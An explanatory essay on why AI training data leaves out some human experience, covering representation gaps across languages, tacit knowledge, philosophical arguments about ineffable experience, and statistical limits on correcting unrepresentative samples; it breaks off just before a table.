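# Gaps in AI training data and human experience that was never recorded

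## What training data leaves out, and two explanations of why

Training data is the text, images and other records from which an AI system learns. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of it is text that people wrote for one another, such as web pages, books, articles and computer code. The model's answers about illness, work or grief come largely from these records. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. But the records are uneven. Some people write a great deal and others almost nothing, and much of what anyone does in a day is never recorded. Researchers disagree about how far collecting more data would fill these gaps.

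### How a language model learns from records

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers gather a very large body of text, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The correct token is the one the writer actually used. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. This procedure lowers the *loss*, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

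The loss is an average, so each kind of text counts in proportion to its share. If one language supplies a fraction *w* of the tokens, the total loss is *w* × (loss in that language) + (1 − *w*) × (loss in everything else), and progress in a language with a tiny *w* barely changes the total. Aeon's *Holes in the web*, a 2025 essay by an AI researcher whose mother tongue is Tamil, gives the shares for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. English makes up 44 per cent of it. Hindi makes up 0.2 per cent, although about 7.5 per cent of the world's people speak it, and Tamil, with more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04 per cent. A *representation gap* is the difference between a group's share of a dataset and its share of the population that a system should serve or describe; for Hindi it is 7.3 percentage points. With these shares, a given improvement in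 predicting Tamil lowers the total loss by about 1/1,100 as much as the same improvement in English. Models carry some of what they learn in one language into another, which reduces the effect.

After pretraining, developers *fine-tune* the model. Experts write good answers for it to imitate, and human raters compare pairs of responses. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* explains that a separate model learns to score responses as the raters would, and the main model then trains towards high scores. Fine-tuning also leaves gaps in coverage. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between two computer scientists, Yann LeCun points out that developers can prepare a model for common questions but that there is no end to the uncommon ones.

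Rare material can become even rarer when the model produces an answer. In Aeon's example, 60 per cent of the statements about favourite foods in the training data name pizza, 30 per cent pasta and 10 per cent biriyani. A model that learned these proportions exactly and sampled its answers from them would name biriyani 10 per cent of the time. Developers often adjust the probabilities to favour likelier answers, which makes output more predictable. If the software squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, pizza rises to 78 per cent and biriyani falls to 2. If it always picks the likeliest answer, biriyani disappears. The excess of pizza comes mostly from fine-tuning and from the way the software chooses among the probabilities. The essay blames next-token prediction, but that pretraining objective by itself rewards a model for matching the proportions in the data.

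### Four kinds of absence

In a hypothetical case, a woman in southern India speaks Telugu, a language that is scarce online, and nurses her dying father at home for several months. A language model's training data will contain little that resembles her experience, and the reasons differ from one part of her life to another.

Some relevant material exists but never reached the model. There may be Telugu health leaflets, newspaper columns on old age, or posts in a local forum that the developer's software missed or a filter rejected as low quality. Institutions also filter out material. Aeon describes a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million people in Asia and Africa and relies mostly on government advisories and material from development organisations. One of its senior leaders acknowledged that it leaves out local practices that may well work, because the research literature does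 not document them. Recognised sources are easier to defend if advice goes wrong. The Indian non-profit SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local practices, village by village, but still struggles to persuade funders and universities to take them seriously.

Other material would be easy to put into words, but nobody recorded it. The daughter could say when she turns her father, which foods he can still swallow and what she tells the neighbours. She mentions some of this to her sister on the phone and the rest to no one, because it is private or too ordinary. *Reporting bias* is people's tendency to leave out what is obvious or not worth saying, so how often something appears in text differs from how often it happens. If she ever writes about these months, she is more likely to describe the night his breathing changed than any of the hundreds of times she brought him water.

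Whole languages are missing from training data. *Why AI Will Never Fully Capture Human Language*, an article in Sapiens by a linguistic anthropologist, estimates that there are about 7,100 natural languages and that only around half have a written form. Recordings help, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice and gesture, and the transcriber has to decide which dialect to treat as standard. Some Shoshone speakers in the United States have rejected a standard written form, partly to protect each tribe's dialect, so a data collector would be wrong to treat its absence as a gap to fill.

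Where people are willing, the remedy is *elicitation*, which means asking them for information they would not have recorded unasked. *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "documentary" knowledge, which a model can look up, and "institutional" knowledge, which experts have never written down and a model can get only by questioning them. This is possible only while the experts are alive. An architect who revives traditional building methods told Aeon that he had missed the chance to learn how to make one kind of limestone-based brick because the last artisan who knew had died.

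The daughter also knows things that she would find hard to say. She can lift her father from bed to chair without hurting him, and if her sister asked how, she would probably show her. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but have not stated, and perhaps cannot state. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives an example from physics. Early builders of one type of high-voltage laser worked from circuit diagrams and set its heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. Scientists who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied that group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. Not all of them needed to know why this helped. It became common knowledge only later that a long lead has too much inductance (resistance to rapid changes in current).

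Data can still reflect tacit knowledge, because its results can be recorded even when its rules are not. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, directly on human judgments of texts and compared its predictions with those based on criteria that could be written out. In all seven fields they studied, from mathematics to humour, the directly trained model captured something that the stated criteria missed. They do not claim that this is tacit knowledge, and they did not train any newer model this way. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes that models should find the patterns in experts' recorded decisions and write them out as steps for novices. Both approaches need a record of the judgments. Nobody has made one of the daughter's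 lifting, and a useful record would be video or measurements of force, since a written note that she moved him at noon captures almost nothing of the skill.

Finally, there is what it feels like for the daughter to nurse her dying father. *Lived experience* is what a person knows or feels from having gone through something, as opposed to having been told about it. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) adopts a dictionary definition that makes the same contrast, between first-hand involvement and representations that other people construct. A reader could learn a good deal from an honest and detailed account by the daughter, but reading it would not give them the experience of nursing a dying father.

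### The sampling account and the limit account

On the *sampling account*, collecting more data from the people and situations left out could supply what is missing. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) make this case in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*. They define a variety of language as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, when, and in what situation. A body of training text is a sample from such a population. If developers train a model mostly on the writing of educated, middle-class white Americans from coastal cities, they have a model of that variety, even if they call it a model of American English. Grieve and colleagues hold that better samples can generally address social bias, both where a system serves some groups badly and where it repeats stereotypes about them. They attribute the stereotypes partly to these groups having had too little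 chance to portray themselves in the data.

On this account, developers can continue pretraining an existing model on a new collection of text instead of starting again. Where no suitable collection exists, Grieve and colleagues suggest combining one that has the right speakers with another that has the right situation. For the daughter, that might mean combining everyday Telugu with conversations among home carers in other languages. The researchers accept that a perfectly balanced sample would still contain the racist views that people express, and they propose giving some sources more weight to offset this.

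Their definition counts conversation as text, so the daughter's telephone calls are part of the population and a better sample could include them. The account does not explain the absence of what she never expresses to anyone, because no sample of texts could include it.

The *limit account* is the view that some of what is missing would stay missing no matter how much data people collected. Collins and Thorne defend a version based on how scientists learn. When Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field, they declined to pursue it for reasons such as its style, its unfamiliar journal and its pattern of citations. Physicists acquire that sort of judgment largely by talking within small, closed groups. As a field matures, some of its tacit knowledge reaches print, "but never all of it". Collins and Thorne allow that people may eventually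 write down any particular trick, as they did with the laser, but claim that some knowledge will always be unwritten because new practices keep arriving before anyone has described them.

Collins and Thorne concede, however, that models which handle speech could in principle pick up some of this knowledge by listening to the experts. They argue that haphazard listening would not be enough, because a physicist learns through a structured apprenticeship. They may be right, but if suitable recordings would supply the knowledge, a defender of the sampling account can fairly count this case as support.

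Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and LeCun argue that the limit lies in language itself. In *AI and the limits of language* (2022), they wrote that a system that learns from language alone will never approach human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". They argued that language compresses information and is poor at conveying irregular shapes, motion and the movements that an apprentice copies from a practitioner. Their examples of what models could not yet do are out of date, but the argument does not depend on them. LeCun still held this view in 2026, when he estimated in an interview with Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, that a child takes in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes in four years, roughly as much as the text used to pretrain a modern model. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since much of what the eye receives is the same from one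 moment to the next. It does show that he applies the limit to text and expects other kinds of data to overcome it. Other critics object to more than the reliance on language. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) call the assumption of "data completeness" itself unfounded.

The two accounts differ on whether more data can close the gap. Let *G* be the gap between how well a system serves well-recorded people and how well it serves people like the daughter, and let *n* be the amount of data from people like her. A simple model is *G* = *c* + *a*/*n*^*b*, where *a* and *b* are positive and *c* is the gap that remains as *n* grows without bound. In the sampling account *c* is zero, so enough data closes the gap, while in the limit account *c* is above zero, so the gap shrinks and then levels off. In an invented example, a gap of 20 points that halves with every tenfold increase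 in data runs 20, 10, 5, 2.5. If 4 of those points remain however much data is added and only the other 16 halve, the gap runs 20, 12, 8, 6.

Real measurements are harder to read than these. Both sequences fall steeply early in the curve, and noise can hide the difference between them. A curve can also flatten because the model is too small or because the new data repeats the old. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, compares training records to the shadows of an object that looks square from the front, triangular from the side and round from above. A thousand more shadows from the front would not reveal the triangle, but one from the side would. No shadow from any angle would reveal that the object is a cup that has to hold water. A floor under one kind of data therefore does not prove that there is a floor under every kind. Researchers can just as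 easily make the opposite error. If they build their test from written records, the test will omit what the records omit, and the gap can appear to close while the unrecorded part remains missing.

Different parts of the daughter's case can get different verdicts. Collecting more data could supply the Telugu leaflets, and a patient interviewer could record most of the routine. Video might convey much of the lifting, though how much is an open question, and no record would give a system the experience of having done it.

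Whether that last absence matters depends on what the model is asked to do. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) observes that a model has never managed a project but can still give advice on managing one, because it draws on text left by people who did the work. Similarly, a doctor who has never nursed a parent can tell a daughter who is nursing hers how to prevent bedsores. If the daughter asks a model instead, the answer has to be right, but it doesn't have to come from experience. A researcher who asks a model to answer a survey in the daughter's place needs much more, because the answers have to match what she would have said after months at the bedside.

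## Philosophical arguments that some experience cannot be put into words

People who say that words cannot capture an experience may mean only that nobody has yet stated what they know, which elicitation could fix. The limit account requires a stronger claim. One such claim is that nobody could state the knowledge, however willing and articulate they were. An even stronger one is that a person cannot have the knowledge without going through the experience, so even a perfect description would not pass it on. Philosophers have argued for both claims since long before language models existed.

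### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, opened *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He had already made the same argument in a physics journal, in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), using the example of a cyclist. He reasoned that riding consists of many small muscular acts, so anyone who knows how to ride must also know how to coordinate them. Yet most cyclists cannot say what these acts are, and some ride well despite having a completely wrong theory of how they stay upright.

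Polanyi's explanation is based on attention. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and he misses if he looks at the bat. Polanyi called awareness of the ball focal and awareness of the bat subsidiary, and held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. People can describe what they know focally, but they are vague or ignorant about what they know only by relying on it. He thought this applied to speech as well. Anyone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to their lips and tongue will find its meaning fades.

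Polanyi answered the objections that motion studies can identify the muscular acts in a skill and that instructors do manage to teach skills. He replied to the first that people could ride bicycles before anyone studied their motions, and that a learner who has practised every fragment must still find the knack of combining them. He replied to the second that teaching works because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions and discovers along the way something the teacher did not say. These answers establish that a cyclist does not ride by consulting statements, but they leave open whether somebody else could write those statements.

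Polanyi's own evidence suggests that other people can sometimes put into words what the person with the knowledge cannot. In one experiment he cites, psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables preceded it, they named the wrong ones. The experimenters knew the right ones and could have listed them. Another of his cases concerns Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice named Gold and recognised him only when he saw a film of Gold walking about. It is hard to think of a verbal description of Gold's walk that would have let Fuchs identify him as the film did.

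A system that predicts from recorded cases needs no such description. In Polanyi's day the British police assembled likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, and he noted that the result was at best one clue among several. Face-recognition software learns from labelled photographs, so nobody has to say what distinguishes one face from another. Polanyi's argument therefore applies much more strongly to written instructions than to recordings. It also applies to advice, because a system that has learned to recognise a pattern may be no better than the cyclist at explaining to a beginner what it has learned.

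### Whether anyone could describe how to ride a bicycle

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, thinks that Polanyi conflated different things. His book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, a division he defends against two reviewers in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was like this, and people can make it explicit a bit at a time. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body, as balancing on a bicycle does. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and includes knowing when it is appropriate to laugh at a joke. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, at least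 "as far as we can foresee". Most activities involve all three. A cyclist in a busy city has to balance and also judge whether drivers there will give way.

Collins's argument about balancing on a bicycle relies on a formula that Polanyi supplied. A cyclist who begins to tip must steer into a curve on the same side, and the radius *r* of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed and α the angle of lean. More exactly, *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan α), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second, the radius should be about 29 metres for a lean of 5 degrees and about 14.5 metres for a lean of 10 degrees. Nobody can calculate this fast enough to stay upright, but a robot with faster reactions might. Collins concludes that the obstacle is the speed of human brains, not the knowledge itself.

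The philosopher Tim Thornton argues in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013) that Collins has described the task of riding a bicycle, not the rider's knowledge of how to do it. On Collins's account, a cyclist's knowledge becomes less tacit when an engineer elsewhere programs a robot to balance a bicycle, even though nothing changes in how the cyclist knows how to ride. Thornton compares this to action at a distance. His objection seems right about knowledge, but it matters less for training data, because a developer who wants a machine to ride needs a good enough record of riding, whether or not the record matches anything in a rider's head.

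Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that some bodily skills cannot be fully described, even in principle. Cheng reads Collins as saying that bodily skill involves too much detail for humans to process in time, and replies that the obstacle is the structure of the skill itself. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. His best wrist angle depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just applied, which depends on his previous wrist angle. These quantities all vary continuously, and the best value of each depends on the others. If-then rules are discrete, so in Cheng's view no list of them, however long, could capture the skill. As evidence, Cheng cites the expert systems of the 1980s, for which engineers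 interviewed specialists and encoded their knowledge as rules. These systems worked in some narrow domains but failed as a general approach.

That failure shows that the rules people wrote were inadequate, not that adequate rules are impossible. The argument about structure doesn't show that either. Polanyi's formula relates three continuous quantities, speed, lean and radius, in a single line, and physicists routinely describe coupled quantities with differential equations. Even crude if-then rules can approximate a continuous skill. Cheng names seven variables in Cook Ding's case. A manual that divided each into 10 levels would need 10 million entries, and one that used 100 levels would need 10^14. Such a manual would be too long for anyone to write or use, but length is the explanation that Cheng set out to replace. Elsewhere in the paper, Cheng accepts that a thick enough manual could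 in theory cover every branch.

Cheng is more persuasive about how machines acquire such skills. Robots now learn dexterous movements by imitation and by trial and error. A robot trained this way stores its skill as a list of numbers that can be copied to another robot, even though nobody can read them as instructions. So even if Cheng is right that words can't capture such skills, a machine might still learn the daughter's lifting from recordings and practice.

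Collective knowledge is harder to dismiss. Collins has spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and can discuss their field with them. Collins and Thorne nevertheless think that he lacks something the physicists' judgments require, because he never served a general apprenticeship in physics, and that a language model would lack it too. The philosopher Stephen Turner doubts that such collective knowledge exists. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins's case repeats an old error, treating claims about logical necessity as facts about groups. Turner would explain the same abilities socially, without assuming knowledge held by the group as a whole. If he is right, a model lacks a history of dealings with other people, and developers could record at least some of those dealings.

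Charles Lowney, one of Collins's reviewers, worries that Collins leaves too little room between explicit knowledge and knowledge that cannot be expressed at all. In the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), he adds knowledge that people can make explicit "inexhaustibly", meaning there is always more to say. Knowledge of a familiar face seems to be an example. Such knowledge need not produce the floor that the limit account predicts, because each further description could bring the gap closer to zero even if none ever closed it.

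### The aroma of coffee

Ludwig Wittgenstein was suspicious of the complaint that words fail. In a short passage of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks why nobody can describe the aroma of coffee. He considers the answer that we lack the words, but asks, "for what are words lacking?" He then asks where we got the idea that such a description must be possible, and whether we have ever felt the lack of one. *The Aroma of Coffee* (Mounce, 1989) takes its title from this passage.

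On one reading of these questions, a person who says that every description of coffee fails should be able to say what a successful one would do. People describe coffee well enough to choose beans, complain that a pot has burnt, and agree that one roast smells more of chocolate than another. If a description succeeds only when it gives the smell to someone who has never smelled anything, then no description of any sensation succeeds, and coffee is not a special case. On this reading, the person complaining wrongly expects a description to replace the thing described.

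Wittgenstein then imagines someone who feels that a few notes of music say something glorious and blames our vocabulary for being unable to express it. He asks why we don't introduce a new one. Some languages have in effect done so for smell. Trott, a researcher who tests language models, reports in the essay *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers agree on words for what they see much more reliably than on words for odours. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people of the Malay Peninsula, name odours as consistently as sights. The limited smell vocabulary of English is therefore a fact about English speakers. A model that learns mostly from English inherits this limitation, and more Jahai speech would help, as the sampling account predicts. But Jahai speakers use their smell words with people who have smelled the things being described. A newcomer with no sense of smell could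 learn from the words which things smell alike, but still wouldn't know what they smell like.

### What only experience can teach

Thomas Nagel argues in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that knowing what an experience is like depends on a point of view. He says a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, which is presumably true of bats. Most bats find their way by making high-pitched cries and detecting the echoes, which is unlike any human sense. A person can imagine having webbed arms and spending the day upside down in an attic, but this only tells them what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

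Nagel then argues that science cannot supply the answer. Science becomes more objective by relying less on any particular kind of observer, so a Martian without eyes could understand lightning as a physical event. But an experience has its character only from the point of view of whoever has it, so a description that leaves out every point of view also leaves out what the experience is like.

Near the end of "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?", Thomas Nagel proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe the structure of experiences to creatures unable to have them. He suggested that people might develop ways of explaining to someone blind from birth what seeing is like, although something would be missing. How much would be missing is partly an empirical question, and studies of people born blind have since produced evidence on it. The loss may not matter for prediction, since a zoologist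 can predict how a bat will turn towards a moth without knowing how its sonar feels.

Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) describes a person who learns about colour only from records. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying colour vision through a black-and-white television. She knows all the physical facts about it, including what happens in the eye and brain when people see a ripe tomato and call it red. Then she leaves the room and sees red. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. If so, she knew every physical fact about colour vision but did not know everything about it, and physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false. Jackson later gave up that conclusion, but the case is still central to the debate.

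Comparing Mary to a language model is misleading in one respect, because Jackson stipulates that her records are physically complete. Before she leaves the room, she could in principle predict every word that anyone will say about a tomato, so the argument gives no reason to expect a failure of prediction. Actual training data is nowhere near complete, and when a model wrongly predicts what people say about an experience, an ordinary gap in the data is usually the simpler explanation.

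David Lewis replied in *What Experience Teaches* (1988) that Mary gains abilities and no new facts. Once she has seen red, she can remember it, imagine it and recognise it on sight. In his view, knowing what red is like consists of these abilities, and lessons can't provide them, much as lectures can't teach anyone to swim. Lewis, whose own example was the taste of Vegemite, accepted that tasting it might be the only practical way to gain the abilities, but thought that sufficiently precise brain surgery could produce them too. Earl Conee objected in 1994 that a woman with no visual imagination would still know what red is like while she was looking at a tomato. He thought Mary gains acquaintance with red, rather than a new fact or an ability.

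These views have different implications for what a machine could lack. If Lewis is right, other kinds of data could supply part of what is missing, since software trained on images can already pick out red things. It is much less clear whether any software imagines red in Lewis's sense. On Conee's view, no record could pass on the acquaintance itself. Both philosophers agree that no true sentence was missing from Mary's library. Like her, a system could write a textbook on colour with nothing false in it, but it would be mistaken if it claimed to have seen the colours.

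L. A. Paul describes a further difficulty with advice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. In standard decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, the sum of *p* × *u* over the possible outcomes, where *p* is an outcome's probability and *u* is its value to the person choosing. Paul argues that the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it will be like for that person, which they cannot know beforehand. Without *u*, they cannot calculate the expected value. It is also unclear whether they should use their values from before or after becoming a parent, since these may differ.

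Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can estimate such values from indirect evidence, including what others tell them. If the daughter's brother were deciding whether to take over the nursing, he could use a system with records from thousands of carers to find out how long the work usually lasts, how often it damages a carer's health, and what share would do it again. Paul accepts that such evidence is relevant, but thinks that a person who decides by it alone has stopped choosing from his own point of view.

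One weakness of the figures is that carers who say they would do it again are judging by values that the nursing may have changed. Records that followed people from before they began nursing until after they stopped would show how their values changed, so better data could still improve the advice. Even with such records, the brother could not know in advance exactly what nursing would be like for him.

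### Experiences that had no name

These arguments treat what people can express as more or less fixed. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes cases in which what people could express changed within a few years. Fricker uses the term *hermeneutical injustice* for the harm people suffer when their society lacks the concepts to make sense of an important part of their experience, because people like them have had too little influence on which concepts it develops.

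Her central case is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University in the early 1970s. A professor there repeatedly touched her and once cornered her in a lift and kissed her. The strain made her ill, and she left when the university would not transfer her. She then applied for unemployment benefit and had to state on the form why she had left. She could not find words for what had happened and gave "personal" reasons, and the office rejected her claim. When Wood told her story to a group of women at Cornell, they found that every one of them had been through something similar. While planning a public meeting about it, they considered several names, including "sexual coercion", before settling on "sexual harassment".

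Wood's form leaves out the important part of what happened. Ten thousand more such forms from those years would mostly have repeated the omission, and a model trained on them would have learned that women often leave jobs for personal reasons. After people compared experiences in a conversation and coined a term, many others could recognise and report what had happened to them, including events from years before. A gap in all the text of one decade can therefore be filled in the next. Some experiences that people have today probably also lack a name, and nobody can list them.

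Rebecca Mason argued in 2011 that Fricker underestimates how much the women already understood. They may have known that they were being mistreated and mainly lacked a term that officials and employers would accept. To the extent that Mason is right, the knowledge existed in private talk, and the case partly fits the sampling account after all. If the women already had the understanding, a researcher needed to listen to different people. If they did not, the women first needed a chance to talk to one another.

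People can also build a better vocabulary on purpose. Trott describes the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which the psychologist Ronald Melzack helped to develop because doctors learned so little from asking patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10. Patients choose from groups of words. "Throbbing" alone conveys little, but grouped with "flickering", "quivering", "pulsing" and "beating" it identifies pain that comes and goes in a rhythm, which may help with a diagnosis. Elaine Scarry discusses the questionnaire in her book *The Body in Pain* (1985), but she holds that pain resists language and that even an outsider who tries hard grasps only a shadow of it. The questionnaire can be useful even if she is right, because a doctor can use the rhythm of a pain without feeling it.

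### Whether any test could find what is missing

Birhane and McGann argue that strong claims about language models rest on two assumptions. *Language completeness* is the assumption that a language is a stable, complete object that one could extract from its traces. *Data completeness* is the assumption that a dataset can contain all of a language's essential characteristics. They reject both on the basis of enactive cognitive science, which understands the mind through a living body's dealings with its surroundings. On this view, language is something people do together. An utterance is always partial, because it responds to someone else and leaves something for the next person to settle. Much of its effect depends on gesture, tone, hesitation and what the speakers leave unsaid, and few of these leave a trace in text. They add that people speak because something is at stake for them, whereas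 a model has no body to look after and no social standing to lose.

Birhane and McGann's example is "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people invent to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "kill". Speakers change the language in response to the systems that process it, so any fixed collection goes out of date. This counts heavily against the assumption of language completeness, but it is less clear that developers need that assumption. The sampling approach of Grieve and colleagues does not, because a sample can be useful without being complete. Models that take in sound also receive some of the tone and hesitation that transcripts lose. Birhane and McGann illustrate their case with a conversation from April 2023 in which ChatGPT lost the thread. They tested no later model, and that failure is a poor guide to current ones. Their point about stakes does not depend on how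 well models perform, so better performance would not refute it, but it also does not predict any particular wrong answer.

Trott asks whether any test could detect what such critics say is missing from models that take in and produce only text. To test one of these models for a capacity, a researcher has to write a question and a correct answer. If that is possible, a model could in principle learn to give the correct answer from text, if only by memorising it. If the capacity is truly ineffable, nobody can write the question. In either case, a written test cannot show that the model lacks something that cannot be put into words.

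Some psychologists hold that understanding a sentence about kicking a ball involves partly re-enacting the sight or movement in the brain. Trott considers the idea that a model trained on text alone should fail any task that requires such re-enactment. He once expected these models to fail on sentences such as "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke", where the reader has to work out what broke, but some respond much as people do. Success shows that the task did not require bodily experience, while failure could have several explanations, including too little training text.

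His argument is sound but limited in two ways. First, a model that could learn an answer from some possible text may not be able to learn it from the text that exists, so failures on verbal tests are still good evidence of gaps in actual records. Second, the dilemma applies only to tests made entirely of words. The people in the shock experiment could not say which syllables they had learned to fear, but their reactions revealed which ones they were. Experimenters can compare what people do with what they say, and some have since measured how much of a judgment is preserved when people put it into words. Similarly, a robot that lifted a patient badly would show a lack that no questionnaire could reveal.

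The nearest thing to a test for lived experience uses judges who have had the experience. Collins, a sociologist, and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same written questions, and other physicists in the field could not reliably tell which answers were his. The same could be done with accounts of nursing a dying parent, some written by carers and some by a model. If former carers could pick out the model's accounts and other readers could not, the model would have missed something that carers know and that shows in writing. If the carers could not pick them out either, the accounts would have matched on everything the judges could detect in writing, but the test could not show whether the model had missed anything else.

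## What statistics says about correcting an unrepresentative sample

A researcher who surveys family carers wants to know about all of them, but only some reply. A developer who collects text has the same problem. Statisticians have worked out when the people who reply can represent those who don't. Their results bear on the sampling account because they show what more records can achieve and what has to come from another source.

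### Three ways for answers to go missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by how the chance that a value is missing relates to the value itself, and researchers still use his classification. Suppose a health service emails everyone in one Indian state who nurses a relative at home and asks whether they are exhausted.

If a faulty server deletes replies purely by chance, the answers are *missing completely at random*. Under the formal definition in *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), the values do not affect the probability of any pattern of gaps. The researcher loses some precision, but the remaining replies still represent everyone.

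Answers are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has observed. For example, older carers may reply less often than younger ones, as long as exhausted and rested carers of the same age reply equally often. The name is misleading because the gaps are not random in the everyday sense. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) found ambiguous definitions of the term even in textbooks.

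Answers about exhaustion are *missing not at random* if exhausted carers reply less often than rested carers who match them on everything the researcher has observed. The missing value itself then affects whether it is missing.

Reweighting can correct for data that are missing at random. Suppose half of all carers are under 50, and that 20 per cent of these younger carers are exhausted, compared with 60 per cent of older ones. Overall, 40 per cent of carers are exhausted. If younger carers send in 80 per cent of the replies to a survey, the raw average is 28 per cent. A researcher who knows from a census that the two groups are equally large can divide each group's share of the population by its share of the replies. Each younger carer then gets a weight of 0.625 and each older one a weight of 2.5, and the weighted average is 40 per cent. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, and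 in this case 1,000 replies carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones.

Now suppose that exhausted carers over 50 are half as likely to reply as rested carers over 50. Only 43 per cent of the older carers who reply are exhausted, and the same weights give an average of 31 per cent. Weighting has removed part of the error, but the estimate is still 9 points too low. The researcher cannot detect this from the replies, because they do not show how the carers who did not reply would have answered. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains that Rubin's missing-at-random condition is untestable, although it is the weakest simple condition under which a researcher can safely ignore how the gaps arose.

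Developers reweight training data in much the same way when they show a model scarce text more often than it appears in the collected data. Grieve and colleagues, for example, propose giving some sources more weight. Reweighting works to the extent that the Telugu speakers who write online resemble those who don't in whatever the model is supposed to learn.

### Why no weight helps a group with no records

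A weighted average multiplies each recorded answer by a weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights. A group with no recorded answers adds nothing to either sum. Its weight can't be calculated either, because the rule for setting it would require dividing by zero. If a developer has no Telugu accounts of nursing a dying parent, giving such accounts more weight won't add any to the training data.

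Ordinary surveys can also leave some people with no chance of taking part. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) gives the example of a web survey that only households with broadband can join. More elaborate methods do not solve this problem. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) develops a method for answers that are missing not at random, but it still assumes that everyone had some chance of taking part. In a simulation in *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024), part of the population had no chance. For one of the quantities, intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time contained it at most about 58 per cent of the time.

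*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) concludes that correcting for such people requires another source of information about them. Without one, a researcher can only assume that they resemble somebody who did reply. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), which corrects Uruguay's 2023 census for people the count missed, acknowledges that it relies on this kind of assumption. It assumes that, among similar households in the same small area, being missed is unrelated to the answers a household would have given. The paper therefore says its method reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

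### How a slight bias outweighs millions of records

Most groups are neither perfectly represented nor wholly absent, so the practical question is how much harm a slight bias does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers it with an equation:

recorded average − true average = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *f* is the fraction of the population that was recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the quantity. This correlation is zero if people with high and low values are equally likely to be recorded.

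The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any sample, however the researcher obtained it. The proof uses a variable *R* that is 1 for each person recorded and 0 for everyone else. The error of the recorded average equals the covariance between *R* and the quantity, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing this standard deviation by *f* gives √((1 − *f*)/*f*).

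Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that all the late polls together had reached at most 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between replying and supporting Donald Trump. In an evenly divided electorate, the correlation would be that size if 0.95 per cent of Trump's supporters replied and 1.05 per cent of everyone else did. For a yes/no question near 50 per cent, σ is 0.5, so the size of the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would typically have as large an error as these 2.3 million replies.

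The table repeats the calculation for larger fractions of the same electorate, with the correlation held at 0.005.

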